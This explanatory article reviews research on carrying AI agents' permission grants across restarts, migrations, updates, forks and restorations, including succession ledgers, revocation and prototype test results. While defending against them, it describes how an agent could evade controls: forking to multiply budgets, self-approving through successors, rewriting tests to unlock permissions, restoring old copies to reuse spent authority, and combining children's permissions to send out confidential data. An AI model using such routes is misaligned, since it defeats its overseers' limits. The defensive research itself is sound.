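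The most permissive rule copies the grant to every accepted successor, which multiplies the budget. Copying also undermines rules that depend on the number of agents. If a release needs approval from two agents, one agent could create a successor and use it to supply the second approval.

### Restarts, migrations, updates and copies

Words like "resume" and "fork" cover different operations. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* (Zhenyu Zhao and Roy Zhao, September 2026) distinguishes these operations by what changes in the agent. It treats an agent as a combination of identity, memory and body, where the body is the agent's versioned code, including its prompts, tools and policies.

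| Operation | What happens | Is it still the same agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Restart | A new process starts in the same environment | Yes |
| Resume | The agent reopens a session or a queued task | Yes, if it loads the same identity, memory and body |
| Migration | The model, harness, computer or chat account changes | Yes, after checks on its identity, memory, body and authority |
| Update | The body changes through its recorded version history | Same line of descent, new version of the body |
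| Identity update | The stored identity, such as the agent's name or values, changes under its own rules | Same line of descent, new version of the identity |
| Replication | Several processes run from the same saved state | They share a history, but only coordination can give one of them sole authority |
| Fork | A separately governed agent starts | No, it has its own identity and private memory |

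The change at 09:50 is an update. If the harness had only crashed and restarted, the grant could reasonably have continued. Replication is riskier because every copy has the same memories and gives the same answers about who it is, so neither can be used to tell which copy is allowed to act.

A migration can accidentally create two copies of an agent if the old one keeps running. The paper's procedure therefore stops the old copy and bars it from further work, which engineers call fencing. It then saves the agent's state, checks it, and loads it in the new location before letting the new copy resume.

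In one test, an established agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, switched from Codex to Claude Code, and moved from Slack to Telegram. It kept its identity, memory, body and the IDs of 22 earlier tasks. In a supervised series, all five ordinary round trips between Codex and another system, Muse, succeeded on the first attempt, and the old copies refused to run after each handover.

Those copies refused because their own software checks a record of which copy has authority. Someone who took the agent's files and credentials could run the agent without that check, and a service such as Slack wouldn't detect this. The paper excludes such copies from its guarantee because stopping them requires enforcement outside the agent.

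Remaining the same agent also doesn't determine what the agent may do. A switch from Codex to Claude Code changes both the model and the harness, but under the definition in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, the agent survives with its memory and unfinished tasks. Zhang and Zhang count the model and harness as part of what the user authorized, so the same switch may suspend the grant. For permissions, their boundary makes more sense because the model chooses the actions and the harness carries them out. A system can follow both views by keeping the agent's memory but asking again about its permissions. *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents* itself requires authorization for any capability the agent gains by moving.

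### Whether one changed agent keeps its grant

Zhang and Zhang's transition envelope, the list of changes that a grant may survive, is a method for deciding this about a single agent. If the grant survives a change, the monitor still limits the agent's active permissions to the fixed ceiling:

active permissions = proposed permissions ∩ ceiling

The active permissions may shrink at any time. They may grow only if the agent meets a condition in the grant, such as passing a test, and never beyond the ceiling.

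Zhang and Zhang suggest watching for six kinds of change, which can overlap. Three affect the agent's parts: what controls its choices (the model, instructions and lasting memory), its tools and credentials, and its sub-agents. The other three are a move to a new phase of the task, outside text becoming a lasting instruction, and changes to the safeguards. A change to the sandbox or approval policy should block further actions unless the change comes through a route outside the agent's control.

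Suppose the maintainer's ceiling includes pushing, but the agent starts with permission only to edit and test, and gains permission to push once its tests pass. If the agent can rewrite the tests, it can obtain that permission at any time. Zhang and Zhang prove that evidence of this kind can never raise the ceiling. They also show that if the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, their analysis can't guarantee any limit below the ceiling. Guaranteeing a lower limit requires evidence the agent can't produce, such as a person's countersignature. Test results may still reduce accidents, since an honest but incompetent agent would fail the tests. *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates what an agent learns from what it may do.

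The method fails if the monitor misses a change. In Zhang and Zhang's example, the harness loads a new network tool without notifying the monitor. The agent then runs its permitted test runner, whose output now goes to the new service. The monitor approves the run because it looks like a local test, and the agent can repeat this any number of times.

Changes that are acceptable individually can also cause problems together. For example, adding a library and editing a configuration file may each be harmless but together open a network connection. Zhang and Zhang therefore recommend that, before allowing an action, the monitor estimate everything the agent could now do. Nobody can predict in general what a shell command will do, so the monitor has to err on the side of caution and will sometimes stop harmless work.

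In their October 2026 paper on self-modifying agents, Zhu and Wang call Zhang and Zhang's method the strongest direct predecessor of their own. Zhang and Zhang do not resolve what happens when one agent has several successors that each pass the same check, or how to revoke a grant across generations. Zhu and Wang start from these two problems.

### A body of code and an authorized generation of it

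Zhu and Wang distinguish a body of code from a generation, which is one authorized lifetime of that body. The same program installed twice under separate grants is one body but two generations, so revoking one grant should not affect the other.

A manifest with exactly eight fields describes the body in their prototype. The system rejects a manifest with a missing or additional field.

| Field | What it identifies |
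|---|---|
| Code digest | The agent's code |
| Model-route digest | How the agent reaches its model |
| Skill-closure digest | Its skills and the software they depend on |
| Memory-policy digest | The rules for its memory |
| Policy-compiler digest | The program that turns policies into enforceable rules |
| Enforcement-configuration digest | The settings of the agent's controls |
| Control path | The route by which its actions reach the required checks |
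| Proposer identifier | Who proposed this version |

The system prompt has no field of its own. Zhu and Wang list prompts and tools among the extensions a real deployment may need. The new prompt at 09:50 would therefore go unrecorded unless the maintainer added a field or already counted the prompt as part of the code.

A generation's ID is a digest of the manifest, the original grant, the parent generation, all earlier ancestors and a sequence number that the system never reuses. Two generations with identical files therefore have different IDs.

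### How a successor takes over

The generations and their permissions are recorded in a ledger outside the agent. A broker consults the ledger before every protected action. When one version replaces another, the ledger goes through these steps:

1. It registers the new version as a candidate. The candidate may run in quarantine but has no authority.
2. It records an approval of this exact generation and manifest from someone independent of whoever proposed the change.
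3. It reserves the authority that the new version will receive. While the reservation lasts, it refuses new spending by the old version.
4. In a single transaction, it checks everything again, fences the old version and activates the new one.

If fencing the old version and activating the new one were separate steps, a crash between them could leave both versions active or neither. If a single transaction does both, protected actions come only from the old version before the handover and only from the new one after it.

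When checking an approval, the ledger looks up who ultimately controls each account, so an agent can't approve its own successor through a second account under the same control. But the prototype doesn't examine the evidence behind an approval, so a careless reviewer's approval counts as much as a careful one's.

In the example, the new version would be only a candidate at 09:50. If an independent reviewer approved it and the handover finished at 09:53, only the new version could push at 09:55. Without that approval, the old version would remain active and the new one would have to wait.

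This assumes that the agent builds its new version separately. If it overwrites its own files and keeps its old identity, the ledger doesn't detect the change, and neither does the broker for single-use permits. Zhu and Wang assume that the identities are authentic, which for a running program would require something like attestation.

### Dividing the 100 units

Suppose the agent has spent 30 of its 100 units. The ledger calculates what is left from the original grant and the recorded receipts, and accepts a handover only if

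units already spent + units available to all active generations ≤ original grant.

A fork in Zhu and Wang's sense replaces one generation with at least two children and fences the parent. This differs from starting a sub-agent, where the parent keeps working. After the first 30 units, the maintainer's agent has these options:

| Proposed step | Units available afterward | Total with the 30 already spent | Allowed? |
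|---|---|---|---|
| One successor with 70 | 70 | 100 | Yes |
| Two children with 40 and 30 | 70 | 100 | Yes |
| Two children with 70 each | 140 | 170 | No |
| The 09:00 version again, with 70 | 70 | 100 | Yes, after a new approval |
| The 09:00 version again, with 100 | 100 | 130 | No |

Checking each child separately would accept the third row, because neither child receives more than the 70 units its parent had left. The rule also applies to later forks, so if the child with 40 units forks again, its children must share whatever remains of those 40.

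The children may also receive less than the full remainder. If they received 40 and 20, the last 10 units would be unusable because the ledger has fenced the parent that held them. Somebody would have to issue a new grant to replace them.

Permission to push can't be divided like a number. In the general theory, a policy may let several generations hold the same permission as long as the ledger counts every holder, but the prototype lets only one active generation hold each protected permission. If reading the repository were protected, only one of a fork's two children could read it, which would make many useful forks impractical.

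Children can also combine permissions that are harmless separately. Suppose one child may read confidential data and another may send email outside the company. Together they could email confidential data outside the company, which neither has permission to do. Zhu and Wang describe each protected action in full, including the data, the destination and the purpose, and require one generation to have authority for the whole action. This works only if the broker can tell that the email contains confidential data.

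The children can't pool their authority by merging either. Each generation has only one parent in this design, so a program that combines code from both branches can't inherit both allocations.

### Restoring an old version

If the new version breaks something, the maintainer may want to restore the 09:00 version. The files can be identical, with a matching manifest digest, but the restored version is still a new generation, with a new sequence number and the current version as its parent. It needs a new approval, and the 30 units remain spent.

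Without this rule, an agent could spend its budget, restore an earlier copy of itself and present the old credential as if the budget were unspent. Restoration could also revive a grant that the maintainer had revoked. The ledger stays outside the agent and never returns to an earlier state, so restoring the agent's files doesn't bring back spent or revoked authority.

The new approval could delay an urgent repair if the reviewer is unavailable. A maintainer could reduce the delay by setting up an independent service to approve restorations from a short list of earlier versions. The service would have to check why each version was withdrawn, so that one withdrawn because of a security flaw isn't restored automatically.

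### Revoking an ancestor

Fencing ends one generation's authority without affecting its successors. Revocation applies when something was wrong with an ancestor, so nobody should rely on what it passed on.

Call the 09:00 version G1 and its successor G2, and suppose G2 forks into G3 and G4. Each generation's record contains a marker for itself and for every ancestor. If the maintainer learns that G2's approval was a mistake, the ledger adds G2's marker to a permanent list. The broker then accepts an action by generation g only if

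markers(g) ∩ revoked markers = ∅.

G3 and G4 both contain G2's marker, so neither can take another protected action once the maintainer revokes G2. Nobody has to find every copy first, because the broker will refuse the next request even from a copy of G4 that was offline during the revocation.

Restoring authority requires a new grant from an issuer independent of whoever proposes the agent. The new generation must have no parent and must get a new set of markers. Relabeling the old grant doesn't count. The maintainer could approve G3's code this way and give it a new budget. Total spending might then exceed the original 100 units, but only because somebody had authorized more. A separate ceiling still limits how much authority all active generations may hold at one time.

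The formal rules allow such a grant only when no generation in the group is active, and the new generation starts as the only active one. This prevents old and new authority from overlapping. But if a healthy branch from G1 were still running, the maintainer would have to stop it before issuing a new grant for G3's code.

Revocation doesn't undo actions that the broker has already accepted, and some of these may still be waiting elsewhere. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe an operator who cancels a task, revokes its token and sees its process end. But a queue has already accepted a message from the task, so a remote worker can still turn an existing reservation into a real effect. In their simulated tests, neither cancellation alone nor revocation in the central ledger stopped such a late action, but a barrier at the service that carries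 out the action did.

The worker may also have a valid grant from someone else, so shutting it down could stop legitimate work. The protocol lets it continue only under authority that doesn't depend on the revoked grant. If a service can't report its pending work, the protocol reports the result as unknown instead of assuming everything has stopped.

### How well the prototype worked

Zhu and Wang tested succession on 32 cases with known correct answers, 14 legitimate and 18 violations. Twenty-four cases changed one of six parts, such as the code or the model route, in one of four ways: a harmless rewrite, narrower permissions, wider permissions or weaker controls. The other eight involved replacements, forks, revocation, restoration, new grants and self-approval.

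They compared their design with four simpler rules:

| Rule | Correct decisions out of 32 | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the grant for the whole session | 14 | Accepted all 18 violations |
| Cancel the grant after any change | 18 | Refused all 14 legitimate cases |
| Revoke along the chain of delegation | 23 | Missed nine violations, including weaker controls and overlapping versions |
| Check each successor against a fixed ceiling | 29 | Missed copied grants and two problems inherited from ancestors |
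| Authorization succession | 32 | None |

Cancelling an agent's permissions after any change stopped every violation but also blocked every legitimate update. Checking each successor separately, which resembles Zhang and Zhang's method, did nearly as well as the full design. The results don't show how often either rule would fail in practice, because Zhu and Wang chose the cases and simplified the competing rules to a few lines of logic. Separate checks may be good enough if an agent never has more than one successor, but they can't protect a shared budget when the agent forks.

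The prototype received the 32 cases through two interfaces, one using direct calls and the other using mailbox messages. All 64 decisions matched the expected answers. Both interfaces use the same ledger, so their agreement shows that both translate the cases correctly but doesn't independently confirm the ledger's logic.

A separately written checker provides better evidence about the logic. It accepted all 64 original records of these runs. Zhu and Wang then altered a security-relevant fact in 28 records and recomputed the surrounding digests so that each record still looked intact. The checker rejected all 28.

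One test interrupted the prototype at 16 points while it was saving a handover to disk. It recovered to the state before the handover in 12 cases and to the completed handover in four, and never left both versions active or neither active. In another test, two candidates competed to replace the same agent. Five yes-or-no choices about the order of events gave 32 schedules, and each ended with one winner and a fenced predecessor. The commands ran one after another on a single ledger, so the test doesn't cover simultaneous requests or a ledger that runs on several machines.

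Finally, the researchers connected the prototype to two public systems. The first, OurArk, creates descendants of an agent's software body. They used it to create a real descendant with 176 inherited files, then restarted the descendant and passed authority to it. The second, the Darwin Gödel Machine, has coding agents modify their own code and keeps an archive of successful variants. The researchers used its own editing tool to make one prewritten change, but did not run its full evolution process, which needs outside model services and other resources.

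In both systems, the broker accepted the successor and refused the predecessor. Each adapter also reproduced all 32 decisions, but these were replays around one changed agent, not 32 separate updates. The broker ran separately alongside the two systems.

Some of this work comes from the same people. Zhenyu Zhao and Roy Zhao developed OurArk and also wrote *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, whose test agent belongs to OurArk. Zhu and Wang wrote the succession design, the revocation protocol and the earlier design for single-use permits, so agreement among those three papers is not independent confirmation. They also tested the succession design themselves.

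### What a real deployment would have to add

The prototype checks that its records refer to the right generation and that the listed proposer and reviewer are under separate control. It has no public-key signatures and doesn't verify who is calling or whether the caller holds a particular key. A program that knew an active generation's ID could claim to be that generation. Proof of possession would address this, provided the agent couldn't copy its key to other processes.

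The prototype also can't merge branches or evaluate general policies. Its permissions are plain labels, and its budgets are whole numbers. More complicated rules, such as a ban on two agents jointly holding certain permissions, appear in the theory but not in the tests.

The proofs rest on ten assumptions. One is complete mediation, which means that every action passes through the permission check. If the maintainer's old version had kept a repository password, fencing that version would not keep it out of the repository. Another is that lineage records are complete. If G4's record left out its ancestor G2, revoking G2 would not stop G4. A deployment therefore has to register each successor, with all its ancestors, before that successor can act.
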